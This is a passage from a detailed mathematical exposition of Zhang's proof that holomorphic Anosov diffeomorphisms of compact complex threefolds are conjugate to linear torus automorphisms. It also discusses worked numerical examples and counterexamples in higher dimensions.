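The first factor tends to zero and the second to infinity, and the definition of an Anosov diffeomorphism does not determine whether their product shrinks or grows. For example, suppose that at a fixed point f contracts one complex direction by a factor of 0.9 and expands two others by factors of 1.2 and 1.5. The product of the contraction and the strongest expansion is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the bound there grows by 35% at every step.

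Volume settles the matter. Let J(f^n)(x) be the Jacobian, the factor by which f^n multiplies volume near x. A complex-linear map multiplies real volume by the square of the modulus of its determinant, and so, in a metric adapted to E^u,

J(f^n)(x) = ‖Qₙ(x)‖² · |det Uₙ(x)|².

The modulus of det Uₙ is a product of d − 1 stretching factors. The largest of them is ‖Uₙ‖, and each of the remaining d − 2 is at least λ^n, up to a constant. Hence ‖Uₙ‖ is smaller than |det Uₙ| by a factor of at least λ^((d−2)n), again up to a constant. Substituting this into the estimate for the curvature gives

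|Rₙ(x)|² ≤ C · λ^(−2(d−2)n) · J(f^n)(x).

Next, integrate over X. The map f^n sends X onto itself and covers each point once, so by the change-of-variables formula the integral of J(f^n) is the total volume of X, whatever n is. Therefore

∫ |Rₙ|² ≤ C · λ^(−2(d−2)n) · vol(X),

and the right-hand side tends to zero when d ≥ 3.

At the hypothetical fixed point, the curvature bound still grows. There f multiplies volume by (0.9 × 1.2 × 1.5)², or about 2.62, at each step, and by about 15,500 over ten steps. But the Jacobian of f^10 has average value 1, so it can be as large as 15,500 on at most 1/15,500 of the space. Curvature may concentrate on sets this small without preventing its integral from tending to zero, and the argument uses only the integral.

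The volume in this computation can be any smooth volume on X, and f need not preserve it. If f did preserve a smooth volume, the Jacobian would be 1 everywhere and the curvature would decay at every point, with no integration required. But nobody knew beforehand that f preserves one, and assuming it would mean assuming transitivity again. As Ghys points out in the 1995 proof, an Anosov diffeomorphism with an absolutely continuous invariant measure (one that has a density with respect to volume) is transitive.

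The exponent d − 2 is the number of expanding directions other than the strongest. On a surface there are none, so the factor λ^(−2(d−2)n) equals 1 and the estimate shows only that the integral stays bounded. For example, the cat map on C²/Z[i]² has contraction and expansion factors of about 0.382 and 2.618, whose product is exactly 1. The invariant connection on that torus is flat, but this estimate cannot prove it.

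For the inverse of the x³ − x − 1 map, each step multiplies the bound on |Rₙ| by 0.755 × 1.151 = 0.869, so the bound falls to a hundredth of its initial size in 33 steps. The connections converge faster, by a factor of 0.755 per step, and need 17 steps for the same reduction. On this torus, however, the standard connection (a = 0 in the coordinate t) is already invariant and flat, so there is no curvature to remove. These figures only illustrate how fast the decay given by the argument would be for another map with the same rates.

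The argument still works when the two expansion rates are unequal. The x³ − 3x + 1 matrix expands by 1.532 and 1.879, and the conformal method fails for it because these rates differ. The relevant product is 0.347 × 1.879, or about 0.653, so the curvature bound falls faster than in the previous example. Because the map preserves volume, this product equals 1/1.532, so the weaker expansion determines how fast the bound falls.

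It remains to pass from the smooth connections ∇ₙ to their limit. Their one-forms Aₙ converge uniformly to A, and the derivatives dAₙ = Rₙ tend to zero in mean square. Although A might not be differentiable, one can multiply by a smooth test function, integrate, and move the derivative onto the test function by integration by parts. In this weak sense dA = 0. That equation includes the Cauchy–Riemann equations for a, and a continuous function that satisfies them weakly is holomorphic. So ∇, which began as a limit of connections that were merely smooth, is itself holomorphic, and its curvature is zero. (Zhang uses the same integration again later, to prove that E^s is holomorphic.)

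### Coordinates in which holonomy is linear

Once a depends only on z, and holomorphically, one can write the preferred coordinate down. It is the solution of t″/t′ = a, that is,

t = ∫ exp(∫ a dz) dz.

For the toy map this formula gives back z/(1 + 2z). Zhang obtains the same function t in more geometric language, from a parallel section of L. It is defined on a small open set of X, takes complex values, and is constant on each piece of unstable leaf in that set. The two integrations leave two constants free, so where two such open sets overlap, their functions are related by t → ct + b, with c and b constant.

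A normalisation removes even this ambiguity. Fix a point x and let B_x be the derivative of t at x in the direction E^s. For points p near x on the stable leaf of x, put

φ_x(p) = (t(p) − t(x)) / B_x.

Replacing t by ct + b does not change φ_x, since b cancels in the numerator and c cancels between numerator and denominator. The map φ_x takes values in the complex line E^s at x, sends x to 0, and has the identity as its derivative at x.

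In these coordinates f is linear. If S₁(x) denotes the restriction of Df to E^s at x, then

φ_{f(x)}(f(p)) = S₁(x) · φ_x(p).

Dynamicists call this a non-stationary linearisation, because the coordinate is a different one at each point of the orbit.

The formula also extends φ_x from a small disc to the entire stable leaf. For any point p on the leaf, f^n(p) is close to f^n(x) when n is large, so it has a local coordinate there. Dividing that coordinate by Sₙ(x), the contraction over n steps, gives the coordinate of p, and the linear formula ensures that every large n gives the same answer. Every vector v in E^s at x is the coordinate of some point. For large n, multiplying v by Sₙ(x) brings it within the range of the local coordinate at f^n(x), and applying f^(−n) to the point with that coordinate gives the point with coordinate v. Each stable leaf is therefore a copy of the entire complex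 plane, with a coordinate that is unique up to scaling once the origin is chosen.

Proposition 3.1 of Ghys's 1995 paper already obtains the same coordinates from a fixed-point argument. The map f acts on the set of all candidate systems of leaf coordinates. Applying f repeatedly moves any two different candidates apart at an exponential rate, and f fixes exactly one candidate. Abouanass found similar coordinates for flows. But this construction treats each leaf separately and shows only that the coordinates vary continuously between leaves. Ghys needed the long argument with Schwarzian derivatives to relate the coordinates on different leaves, and the relations it gave were Möbius transformations. Abouanass obtained the Möbius property for flows by assuming transitivity.

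Zhang's coordinates on neighbouring leaves are related from the start, because they all come from one function t on an open set of X. Let y be a point near x on the same unstable leaf, and let h be the holonomy from the stable leaf of x to that of y. Sliding along an unstable leaf does not change t, so t(h(p)) = t(p) and t(y) = t(x). It follows that

φ_y(h(p)) = (t(p) − t(x)) / B_y = (B_x / B_y) · φ_x(p).

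The holonomy multiplies the coordinate by the constant B_x/B_y, which is the derivative of h at x. For d ≥ 3, this short computation replaces Ghys's measure on the stable leaves and the combinatorial argument that the measure is zero.

### From small pieces to whole leaves

The formula holds at first only for points p close to x. To extend it, we take a disc of arbitrarily large radius R around x in the stable leaf and slide it along a short path in the unstable leaf from x to y. This can fail only if, at some moment before the end, a point of the disc goes to infinity within its new stable leaf.

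With Möbius transformations this can happen. Suppose that the holonomy at time s, for s between 0 and 1, were

z → z/(1 − sz).

It stays well behaved near z = 0, but the point z = 2 moves outward and reaches infinity at s = 1/2. Ghys used transitivity to exclude this behaviour.

Linear holonomy has the form z → m(s)·z, where m(s) is the derivative of the holonomy at x. The point x slides along the whole chosen path, so m(s) is defined, continuous and nonzero for every s from 0 to 1. At time s the image of the disc is a disc of radius |m(s)|·R, and all these discs stay in a bounded region. Suppose the holonomy of the disc failed to exist at some first time s₀. The images just before s₀ converge to the disc given by the formula at s₀, so the holonomy exists at s₀. By compactness it continues a little beyond s₀, which contradicts the choice of s₀. The holonomy therefore carries the whole disc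 into the stable leaf of y.

Since R was arbitrary, the holonomy is defined on the entire leaf and agrees with an invertible linear map from one complex line to the other, so it is a biholomorphic map between whole stable leaves. Composing finitely many short slides extends this to points y far from x on the unstable leaf.

### The torus

The rest of Ghys's proof of Theorem B applies unchanged because it does not use transitivity. On the universal cover of X, global holonomy implies that any two stable leaves meet exactly the same unstable leaves. The local functions t therefore fit together into one function T from the universal cover to C. This function maps each stable leaf bijectively onto C, and each of its level sets is a single unstable leaf.

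As in Theorem B, every loop in X that cannot shrink to a point changes the value of T by an affine map without fixed points, which must be a translation. If the map fixed a value, the loop would carry an unstable leaf of the universal cover to itself, and the corresponding leaf in X would contain a loop that cannot shrink to a point within the leaf. This is impossible because unstable leaves are diffeomorphic to Euclidean space. For the same reason, two loops give the same translation only if one can be deformed into the other.

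On C³/Z[i]³ one can write these translations out. Going round the loop that corresponds to three Gaussian integers (m₁, m₂, m₃) changes t = z₁ + 1.325·z₂ + 1.755·z₃ by

m₁ + 1.325·m₂ + 1.755·m₃.

With the exact coefficients instead of these rounded ones, the sum is zero only if all three integers are zero. The torus's six independent loops act as six independent translations of a plane. Six such translations cannot form a lattice in the plane, and their combinations come arbitrarily close to every point of it. This does not affect the argument, which uses only the facts that translations commute and that none except the identity has finite order.

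The fundamental group of X is therefore abelian and has no elements of finite order except the identity. The universal cover is a product of C and an unstable leaf, so it can be contracted to a point. A compact manifold with these two properties has the same homotopy type as a torus, meaning that the two are equivalent up to continuous deformation. Ghys then cites a theorem of Wu-Chung Hsiang and Julius Shaneson that a smooth manifold with the homotopy type of a torus is homeomorphic to one. The theorem does not give a diffeomorphism, and in real dimensions five and above, some smooth manifolds are homeomorphic but not diffeomorphic to a torus.

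Because X is a topological torus, the Franks–Manning theorem gives a topological conjugacy between f and a linear automorphism. Linear Anosov automorphisms of a torus have dense orbits, and the conjugacy maps these to dense orbits of f. Every codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism is therefore transitive, a property Ghys had to assume in 1995.

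## Second and third steps: from a topological torus to a complex torus

Theorem 1.1 identifies X only up to homeomorphism. The conjugacy h between f and the linear map may be only Hölder continuous, so one cannot use it to transfer the complex structure of X to the torus. In complex dimension three and above, X could still be a nonstandard torus.

Knowing that the map is linear would not be enough either. Zhang pointed out in June 2026 that the maps Xu and Zhang built on nonstandard tori of complex dimension five and above are linear automorphisms of the underlying real torus, and that they are holomorphic for both the nonstandard and the standard complex structures. Those maps are not Anosov, so a proof for Anosov maps has to use the contraction and expansion a second time, to determine the complex structure.

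Zhang gets from a topological torus to a complex torus with two theorems. Theorem 1.3 states that if E^s has complex dimension one, then E^s and E^u are both holomorphic. Theorem 1.2 states that if X is homeomorphic to a torus and E^s and E^u are both holomorphic, then X is a complex torus and f is biholomorphically conjugate to an automorphism of it. Theorem 1.3 is applied first, because it gives the holomorphicity that Theorem 1.2 assumes.

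Both proofs take place on the universal cover of X. Write V for R^(2d) and Γ for the lattice Z^(2d), so that the linear model is an integer matrix A acting on V/Γ. Lifting f and h to the universal cover gives maps F and H with

H ∘ F = A ∘ H.

The space V splits into a subspace V^s that A contracts and a subspace V^u that A expands. The map H takes each stable leaf to a translate of V^s and each unstable leaf to a translate of V^u. Every stable leaf in the universal cover therefore meets every unstable leaf in exactly one point.

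Each loop in X corresponds to a vector γ in Γ. Going round the loop moves the points of the universal cover by a map called a deck transformation,

Φ_γ = H⁻¹ ∘ L_γ ∘ H,

where L_γ is translation by γ. In the coordinates that H provides, a deck transformation is just a translation. It is also holomorphic, because the universal cover gets its complex structure from X.

### A one-form that f rescales

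Let p be the point with H(p) = 0, which F fixes, and let S be the stable leaf through p. The first step gave S a coordinate φ that identifies it with C and in which F is multiplication by a number μ, with 0 < |μ| < 1. For any point x of the universal cover, let

q(x) = φ(the point where the unstable leaf through x meets S).

Up to scaling and an additive constant, q is the function T from the first step. It is holomorphic because E^u is, and it satisfies q(F(x)) = μ·q(x). Like T, q changes by an affine map without fixed points under each deck transformation Φ_γ with γ ≠ 0. Such a map is a translation z → z + c_γ.

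Adding a constant to q does not change its derivative dq. All the points of the universal cover that lie over one point of X therefore give the same value of dq, which defines a one-form θ on X. This form is holomorphic and nowhere zero. It is also closed, meaning that near each point it is the derivative of a function. Finally,

ker θ = E^u and f*θ = μ·θ,

where f*θ is the pull-back of θ by f.

The second equation means that f contracts by the same factor μ across the unstable leaves at every point of X. Real Anosov maps need not have such a constant factor. For example, the rippled cat map still has the periodic orbit (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2). The contraction per step averages 0.388 along this orbit but is 0.366 at the origin, so no single μ works for both.

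One can also limit μ to finitely many values without using derivatives, by looking at how f acts on loops. Since F ∘ Φ_γ = Φ_(Aγ) ∘ F, the translations satisfy c_(Aγ) = μ·c_γ, so μ is an eigenvalue of the integer matrix A. For the inverse of the x³ − x − 1 map on C³/Z[i]³, θ is the derivative of the function t = z₁ + 1.325·z₂ + 1.755·z₃ from the first step, and μ is 0.755.

The form θ is enough to exclude the Blanchard–Sommese threefolds over an elliptic curve C. The directions along the fibres of such a threefold form two copies of the line bundle L, so a holomorphic one-form restricted to the fibres is a section of two copies of the dual bundle. The dual bundle has negative degree, so this section must be zero. Every holomorphic one-form on the threefold therefore comes from C, and where it is not zero its kernel consists of the directions along the fibres. If θ were a form on such a threefold,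 the unstable leaves would be the fibres, which are compact. But unstable leaves are copies of Euclidean space, so these threefolds have no holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism. This argument does not cover nonstandard tori that nobody has yet described, so the proof has to continue.

### Why the distortion argument stops here

The remaining step in the proof of Theorem 1.3 is to show that E^s is holomorphic, or equivalently that the holonomy along stable leaves, from one unstable leaf to another, is a holomorphic map. When d ≥ 3, these unstable leaves have complex dimension at least two.

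Ghys proved that E^u is holomorphic by showing that the corresponding holonomy preserves angles. A holomorphic map in two variables need not preserve angles. The converse also fails, since complex conjugation of both coordinates preserves all angles and the orientation of the real four-dimensional space but is not holomorphic. There are also far too few angle-preserving maps to work with, because by a theorem of Joseph Liouville they are all Möbius transformations in real dimension three and above.

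Zhang leaves angles aside and works with the Cauchy–Riemann equations directly. For a function u of one complex variable z = x + iy, the antiholomorphic derivative is

∂̄u = ½(∂u/∂x + i·∂u/∂y).

The antiholomorphic derivative of a function u is zero exactly when u is holomorphic. For example, it is zero for z² and 1 for the conjugate of z. For a vector field on X, one writes the field in holomorphic coordinates and takes the antiholomorphic derivative of each component with respect to each coordinate.

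The form θ is zero on E^u and nowhere zero on E^s, so at each point x there is a unique vector e(x) in E^s with θ(e(x)) = 1. If the vector field e is holomorphic, then so is E^s, the complex line field it spans. But so far e is only known to be continuous, so ∂̄e might not exist.

### Approximating the stable direction

Choose any smooth vector field e₀ on X with θ(e₀) = 1. It need not point along E^s. Then put

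e_n(x) = μ^n · (Df^n)⁻¹ · e₀(f^n(x)).

This takes the vector of e₀ at f^n(x), carries it back to x with the inverse of the derivative, and multiplies it by μ^n. Carrying the vector back shrinks any component in E^u and stretches the component in E^s by μ^(−n), which the factor μ^n cancels.

To see how fast these fields converge, note that the same formula with e in place of e₀ gives back e itself, since f multiplies e by μ. Subtracting,

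e_n(x) − e(x) = μ^n · U_n(x)⁻¹ · (e₀ − e)(f^n(x)),

where U_n(x) is again the restriction of Df^n to E^u. (The difference e₀ − e lies in E^u because θ is 1 on both fields.) The right-hand side is at most a constant times (|μ|/λ)^n, so e_n converges uniformly to e.

On C³/Z[i]³, with the inverse of the x³ − x − 1 map, one can start from the constant field e₀ = (1, 0, 0). The formula gives

e₅ = (0.245, 0.245, 0.245),

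e₁₀ = (0.180, 0.300, 0.240),

and the limit is e = (0.177, 0.311, 0.234), which spans E^s. Over many steps the error shrinks by an average factor of 0.755/1.151, or about 0.656, per step.

All the fields in this example are constant, so their antiholomorphic derivatives are zero from the start. In general they are not, and the question is whether they disappear in the limit. Because f is holomorphic, the matrix (Df^n)⁻¹ depends holomorphically on x and contributes nothing to ∂̄e_n. Only e₀(f^n(x)) does, and the chain rule gives

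∂̄e_n(x) = μ^n · (Df^n)⁻¹ · ∂̄e₀(f^n(x)) · conj(Df^n),

where conj stands for complex conjugation.

The last factor is dangerous, since it can be as large as the strongest stretch ‖U_n(x)‖. If ∂̄e₀ had a component along E^s, the first two factors would cancel on it, as they do for e₀, and the product could grow exponentially. But θ(e₀) is the constant 1 and θ is holomorphic, so

θ(∂̄e₀) = ∂̄(θ(e₀)) = 0.

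All values of ∂̄e₀ therefore lie in E^u, where (Df^n)⁻¹ contracts. Writing m(U_n(x)) for the weakest stretch in E^u over n steps, we get

|∂̄e_n(x)| ≤ C · |μ|^n · ‖U_n(x)‖ / m(U_n(x)).

The quotient on the right is the ratio of strongest to weakest stretch, whose growth made the conformal argument fail. Here the factor |μ|^n counteracts that growth. For the x³ − 3x + 1 matrix, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.879/1.532, or 1.227, per step, but μ is 0.347, so the bound is multiplied by 0.426 at each step.

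Even so, the bound need not fall at every point. At the hypothetical fixed point from the first step, with contraction 0.9 and expansions 1.2 and 1.5, it grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.5/1.2 = 1.125 per step. Zhang again uses volume to control the average. The formula for the Jacobian from the first step becomes

J(f^n)(x) = |μ|^(2n) · |det U_n(x)|².

Once n is large enough for f^n to stretch every direction in E^u, the product of the stretches is at least as large as the strongest one, so |det U_n(x)| ≥ ‖U_n(x)‖. Squaring the previous bound then gives

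|∂̄e_n(x)|² ≤ C · λ^(−2n) · J(f^n)(x).

As in the first step, the integral of J(f^n) over X is the volume of X for every n, and hence

∫ |∂̄e_n|² ≤ C · λ^(−2n) · vol(X),

which tends to zero. The curvature estimate in the first step decayed at a rate that depended on the number of spare expanding directions, d − 2. Here the decay comes from the contraction of E^u on the return journey, so the rate is the same in every dimension.

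The fields e_n thus converge uniformly to e, while their antiholomorphic derivatives tend to zero in mean square. As with the invariant connection, e therefore satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations in the weak sense, so it is holomorphic. Since e has no zeros, E^s is a holomorphic direction.

X now has one closed holomorphic one-form and one holomorphic vector field, but existing criteria for complex tori require more. Catanese and colleagues quote a theorem that a d-dimensional compact complex manifold with the same cohomology ring as a torus is a complex torus if it has exactly d independent closed holomorphic one-forms. They also proved that three independent holomorphic vector fields are enough for a threefold with the homotopy type of a torus and a trivial canonical bundle. Zhang shows that every translation of V is holomorphic, rather than looking for the missing forms or fields one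 at a time.

### Splitting the translations

Theorem 1.2 makes no assumption about the dimensions of E^s and E^u. Cantat's 2004 theorem also assumes that both directions are holomorphic, but it requires X to be projective. Zhang instead requires X to be homeomorphic to a torus.

For any vector v in V, one can define

Φ_v = H⁻¹ ∘ L_v ∘ H,

by the same formula as for deck transformations. When v is in the lattice, Φ_v is holomorphic. For other vectors, nothing so far guarantees more than continuity. If Φ_v turned out to be holomorphic for every v, the complex structure would look the same from every point of V, as it does on a complex torus.

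Every lattice vector γ is the sum of a stable part γ_s in V^s and an unstable part γ_u in V^u, and these are usually not lattice vectors. For the ordinary cat map,

(1, 0) = (0.276, −0.447) + (0.724, 0.447),

with the stable part first. The idea is to show that Φ is holomorphic for each part separately.

Let S and U be the stable and unstable leaves through p. Any point x of the universal cover corresponds to a pair (s, u), where the unstable leaf through x meets S at s and the stable leaf through x meets U at u. Since both families of leaves are holomorphic, this correspondence is biholomorphic, and the universal cover is the product S × U as a complex manifold. This step is why Theorem 1.2 requires both directions to be holomorphic. If E^s were only continuous, the map from x to u might be only continuous too.

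In these coordinates H(x) = H(s) + H(u), with H(s) in V^s and H(u) in V^u. The deck transformation Φ_γ adds γ_s to the first term and γ_u to the second. It therefore acts on s and u independently,

(s, u) → (ρ(s), σ(u)),

and because Φ_γ is holomorphic, so are ρ and σ. Now apply ρ to s and leave u alone. The result is again a holomorphic map of the universal cover, and H turns it into translation by γ_s. So Φ is holomorphic for the vector γ_s, and the same argument works for γ_u.

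These vectors approximate all the others. In the cat map example, the lattice vector (13, 8) is about 15 units long but points almost exactly along V^u, so its stable part has length only 0.03. Integer multiples of that stable part come within 0.015 of every point on the line V^s. Longer lattice vectors, built from later Fibonacci numbers, have still shorter stable parts, so the stable parts are dense in V^s.

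For a general linear Anosov map, density holds because every unstable leaf is dense in the torus. Equivalently, Γ + V^u is dense in V. Projecting this set to V^s along V^u gives exactly the stable parts of lattice vectors, so these are dense in V^s. The same argument with stable leaves shows that the unstable parts are dense in V^u.

For any vector a in V^s, there are lattice vectors whose stable parts converge to a. The corresponding holomorphic maps converge to Φ_a uniformly on compact sets, so Φ_a is holomorphic. Its inverse, Φ_(−a), is holomorphic for the same reason. The argument for V^u is identical. Every v in V is the sum of a vector in V^s and a vector in V^u, and Φ_v is the composition of the two corresponding maps, so Φ_v is biholomorphic.

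### From a continuous conjugacy to a smooth one

Each map Φ_v is now smooth as a map of the universal cover. But H itself might still be no better than Hölder continuous, because the way Φ_v depends on v involves H. Applying Φ_v to the fixed point p gives

Φ_v(p) = H⁻¹(v),

so H⁻¹ is smooth precisely when Φ_v(p) varies smoothly with v.

In one real dimension there is an elementary way to see that H must have a derivative. A continuous, increasing function H on the line is differentiable at some point y, and in fact at almost every point. Given any other point x, choose v so that Φ_v(x) = y. Then

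H(x) = H(Φ_v(x)) − v,

and the same relation holds at all points near x. Since Φ_v is smooth and H is differentiable at y, H is also differentiable at x. The translations thus carry differentiability from one point to every other.

In higher dimensions a homeomorphism may have no derivative anywhere, so this argument cannot begin. Zhang uses a theorem that Salomon Bochner and Deane Montgomery proved in the 1940s. Suppose a locally compact group acts continuously on a smooth manifold, only the identity element fixes every point, and each group element acts by a smooth map. Then the group is a Lie group (a group that is also a smooth manifold), and the action is smooth in the group element and the point together. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Lie transformation group* also gives versions for maps with only k continuous derivatives, and credits the case k = 1 to M. Kuranishi.

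Here the group is V with addition, and v acts by Φ_v. The theorem implies that H⁻¹, the map v → Φ_v(p), is smooth. Its derivative at 0 is injective. If it sent a nonzero vector w to zero, Φ_{tw} would fix p for every real t, which is impossible because Φ_v moves every point unless v = 0. Since V and the universal cover have the same dimension, H⁻¹ has a smooth inverse near 0 and, by translation, near every other point. So H is a diffeomorphism.

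The rippled cat map shows where this reasoning fails for real maps. Its stable and unstable directions are once continuously differentiable because the leaves have real dimension one. Its deck transformations split as before, into parts that are once continuously differentiable. If all limits of these parts were also continuously differentiable, Kuranishi's version of the theorem would give the conjugacy a derivative everywhere, but it has none at the origin. Some of the limits are therefore not continuously differentiable, which cannot happen with limits of holomorphic maps.

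Since H is smooth, it carries the complex structure of the universal cover over to V. At each point of V this gives a matrix J₀ with J₀² = −1, which acts as multiplication by i. All translations are holomorphic for J₀, so the matrix is the same at every point. V with a constant J₀ is a copy of C^d, and its quotient by Γ is a complex torus. The map h from X to this torus is biholomorphic. Since F is holomorphic, A commutes with J₀ and is therefore complex linear.

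Once H is smooth, the theorem that Zhang proved in June would also finish the argument, since a diffeomorphism between compact manifolds is bi-Lipschitz. That theorem requires a bound on how much the conjugacy distorts distances, but assumes nothing about the regularity of E^s and E^u. Theorem 1.2 applies to any continuous conjugacy, provided that E^s and E^u are both holomorphic.

### Theorem A and complex threefolds

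Theorems 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 together imply the main result, Theorem A in Zhang's paper. Let f be a codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact connected complex manifold X. Replacing f by its inverse if necessary, we may assume that E^s has complex dimension one. By Theorem 1.1, X is a topological torus and there is a conjugacy h. The proof of Theorem 1.3 uses h to construct θ and shows that both directions are holomorphic. By Theorem 1.2, X is a complex torus and h is a biholomorphic conjugacy from f to a linear automorphism. The same h also conjugates the inverse maps, so the result holds for the original f even if we replaced it by its inverse.

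In dimension three the codimension-one condition always holds, and the conclusion takes the following form.

> Let f be a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a compact connected complex threefold X. Then there are a lattice Λ in C³, a complex 3 × 3 matrix M that maps Λ onto itself and has no eigenvalue of modulus 1, and a biholomorphic map h from X to C³/Λ such that h ∘ f = M ∘ h.

Every such f now has several properties that nobody could assume beforehand. It preserves a smooth volume, because a matrix that maps a lattice onto itself has a determinant of modulus 1. This rules out the hypothetical fixed point with rates 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, whose product is 1.62. At any point of period n, the eigenvalues of Df^n are the n-th powers of the eigenvalues of M. Ghys and Cantat had never seen a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism with a non-holomorphic direction, and none exists on a threefold, because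 E^s and E^u are constant in the coordinates of C³.

No nonstandard torus of complex dimension three can have a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism. This includes nonstandard tori with a trivial canonical bundle and no nonconstant meromorphic functions, the case that Catanese and colleagues found difficult. Theorem A does not settle whether such tori exist.

Describing all holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms of threefolds is now a problem in linear algebra. One needs an integer 6 × 6 matrix A of determinant ±1 with no eigenvalue of modulus 1, and a real matrix J₀ with J₀² = −1 that commutes with A. For some A there are only finitely many choices of J₀. For example, the companion matrix of x⁶ + x + 1 has six distinct eigenvalues, which form three non-real conjugate pairs, and none has modulus 1. Each pair corresponds to a real plane. In suitable coordinates, A rotates and rescales this plane,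 and J₀ must act on it as one of the two quarter-turns. This gives 2³ = 8 constant complex structures, and Zhang's June paper shows that no other complex structure on the torus makes this map holomorphic.

Other matrices allow infinitely many choices. As a real 6 × 6 matrix, the x³ − x − 1 example on C³/Z[i]³ has every eigenvalue twice. It multiplies every vector in a real plane by 1.325, so it commutes with any J₀ on that plane. Varying J₀ gives a continuous family of complex tori on which the same integer matrix acts as a holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism.

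## Why the proof stops short of the full conjecture

Theorem A does not cover maps whose E^s and E^u both have complex dimension two or more. This leaves out d − 3 of the d − 1 possible splittings in dimension d, starting with 2 + 2 in dimension four.

Some news reports dropped this restriction. Yicai Global first mentioned the three-dimensional conjecture but then referred to "the proof of the Ghys conjecture". 朱 stated the conjecture for all compact complex manifolds and later wrote that the team had completely solved it. That claim is too strong, since the conjecture remains open in general in higher dimensions, as Zhang writes in the paper. 盛 correctly limited the result to dimension three.

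The three theorems behind Theorem A run into different obstacles in higher codimension, and two explicit examples show most of them.

### Cantat's fourfold

Theorem 1.1 concludes that X is homeomorphic to a torus. This is false for Cantat's quotient of T × T, which identifies (a, b) with (a + τ, −b), where τ = (1/2, 1/2). The matrix acting on each factor, M, has rows (3, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 4.236 and −0.236. Each occurs once in each factor, so E^s and E^u both have complex dimension two. (The cat matrix would not work here, because it sends τ to (1/2, 0).)

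One can see exactly where the proof of Theorem 1.1 breaks down. In codimension one, the loops in X act on a single complex coordinate without fixed points, which forces them to act as translations. The corresponding coordinate on T is

s(a) = a₁ − 1.618·a₂,

which is constant on unstable leaves and which M multiplies by −0.236. On T × T there are two of these coordinates, s = s(a) and s′ = s(b). Since s(τ) = −0.309, the identification acts on them by

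(s, s′) → (s − 0.309, −s′).

This map has no fixed point, because it always changes s, but it is not a translation, because it reverses s′. It also does not commute with a loop that adds a constant k to s′, because composing them in one order gives −s′ − k and in the other gives −s′ + k. The fundamental group is therefore not abelian, so the quotient cannot be homeomorphic to a torus.

The example is otherwise ordinary. The quotient is a projective manifold, both of its invariant directions are holomorphic, and T × T is a double cover of it.

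Theorem 1.2 implies the conjecture when X is homeomorphic to a finite quotient of a torus and E^s and E^u are holomorphic. The map f lifts to the covering torus, which is a complex torus by Theorem 1.2. The finite group acts on it by holomorphic maps, which are affine on a complex torus, so the conjecture holds for X.

### A nilmanifold of complex dimension six

Theorem 1.3 concludes that E^s and E^u are holomorphic. Zhang ends the paper with an example in which neither is. The space is a quotient of C⁶ with the multiplication

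(x, y, z, a, b, c) · (x′, y′, z′, a′, b′, c′) = (x + x′, y + y′, z + z′ + x̄·y′, a + a′, b + b′, c + c′ + ā·b′),

where a bar denotes complex conjugation. These are two copies of a complex Heisenberg group with a conjugate added to the law. Multiplying on the left by a fixed element is holomorphic, since the bars then fall only on the fixed element's entries. Multiplying on the right by a fixed element is generally not holomorphic. If a lattice acts on the left, the quotient is therefore a complex manifold.

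The lattice comes from the ring R = Z[i, √3], the numbers p + q√3 with p and q Gaussian integers. Let σ be the operation that replaces √3 by −√3 and leaves i alone. Then

Γ = {(α, β, γ, σ(α), σ(β), σ(γ)) : α, β, γ in R}.

There are two copies of the group because the elements of R come arbitrarily close to one another in the complex plane, so α, β and γ alone would not form a lattice. For example, 26 − 15√3 is only about 0.019, but σ sends it to 26 + 15√3, which is about 52. In general, α and σ(α) cannot both be small unless α = 0. The set Γ is closed under the multiplication because σ commutes with complex conjugation.

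Let λ = 2 + √3 ≈ 3.732. Its inverse is 2 − √3 = σ(λ). The map F multiplies the six coordinates by the following factors.

| Coordinate | Factor | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | λ² | 13.928 | unstable |
| y | λ⁻¹ | 0.268 | stable |
| z | λ | 3.732 | unstable |
| a | λ⁻² | 0.072 | stable |
| b | λ | 3.732 | unstable |
| c | λ⁻¹ | 0.268 | stable |

The group law contains the term x̄·y′, so for F to respect it, the factor for z must equal the product of the factors for x and y. Since λ is real, the bar does not affect this condition, which holds because λ² · λ⁻¹ = λ. In the second copy the condition is λ⁻² · λ = λ⁻¹, which also holds. Since σ(λ) = λ⁻¹, σ sends the factors on the first three coordinates to those on the last three, so F maps Γ to itself. F therefore induces a holomorphic map f from the compact manifold M = Γ\G to itself, where G is C⁶ with this multiplication. No factor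 has modulus 1, so f is Anosov, with a 3 + 3 splitting.

The factors in the table describe arrows that move with the group, and these differ slightly from the coordinate directions. Multiplying (x, y, z) on the right by a small element (0, ε, 0) gives (x, y + ε, z + x̄·ε). In the first three coordinates, the stable arrow is thus

Y = (0, 1, x̄).

F sends Y to (0, λ⁻¹, λ·x̄), which is λ⁻¹ times (0, 1, λ²·x̄), the arrow Y at the image point. This confirms that the arrow contracts by a factor of 0.268 per step.

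E^s is spanned by Y and the coordinate directions a and c. As x varies, E^s tilts towards the z direction with slope x̄. A holomorphic family of subspaces would have a holomorphic slope, and x̄ is not holomorphic, so E^s is not holomorphic. In the second copy, E^u contains the arrow B = (0, 1, ā) and tilts with slope ā, so E^u is not holomorphic either. Zhang phrases this with antiholomorphic derivatives. If E^s were holomorphic, the antiholomorphic derivatives of every smooth vector field in E^s would also lie in E^s. But the derivative of Y in the x̄ direction is the unit arrow in the z direction, which lies outside E^s.

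Ghys and Cantat knew of no such example. This one is smooth and explicit. It satisfies the conjecture because M is a complex nilmanifold and f is an automorphism of it, so the identity map serves as the biholomorphic conjugacy. A proof of the full conjecture will therefore have to work without first showing that E^s and E^u are holomorphic.

The construction is a complex analogue of the Borel–Smale automorphism, a map from the 1960s on a nilmanifold of real dimension six. Mathematicians still test theorems about Anosov maps on the real version. For example, *On the stability of rank-one factors for Anosov Z^k-actions* (2026) applies its main theorem to the Borel–Smale automorphism and shows that a certain fibration of the nilmanifold persists under small perturbations of the dynamics.

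### Where the volume estimate fails

The proof of Theorem 1.3 depends on antiholomorphic derivatives that tend to zero. On M, the corresponding calculation for Y has three factors per step: the contraction of Y, the inverse of the expansion in the z direction, and the expansion in the x direction. Their product is

0.268 × (1/3.732) × 13.928 = 1,

up to rounding. The antiholomorphic derivative of Y is the same size after a thousand steps as at the start.

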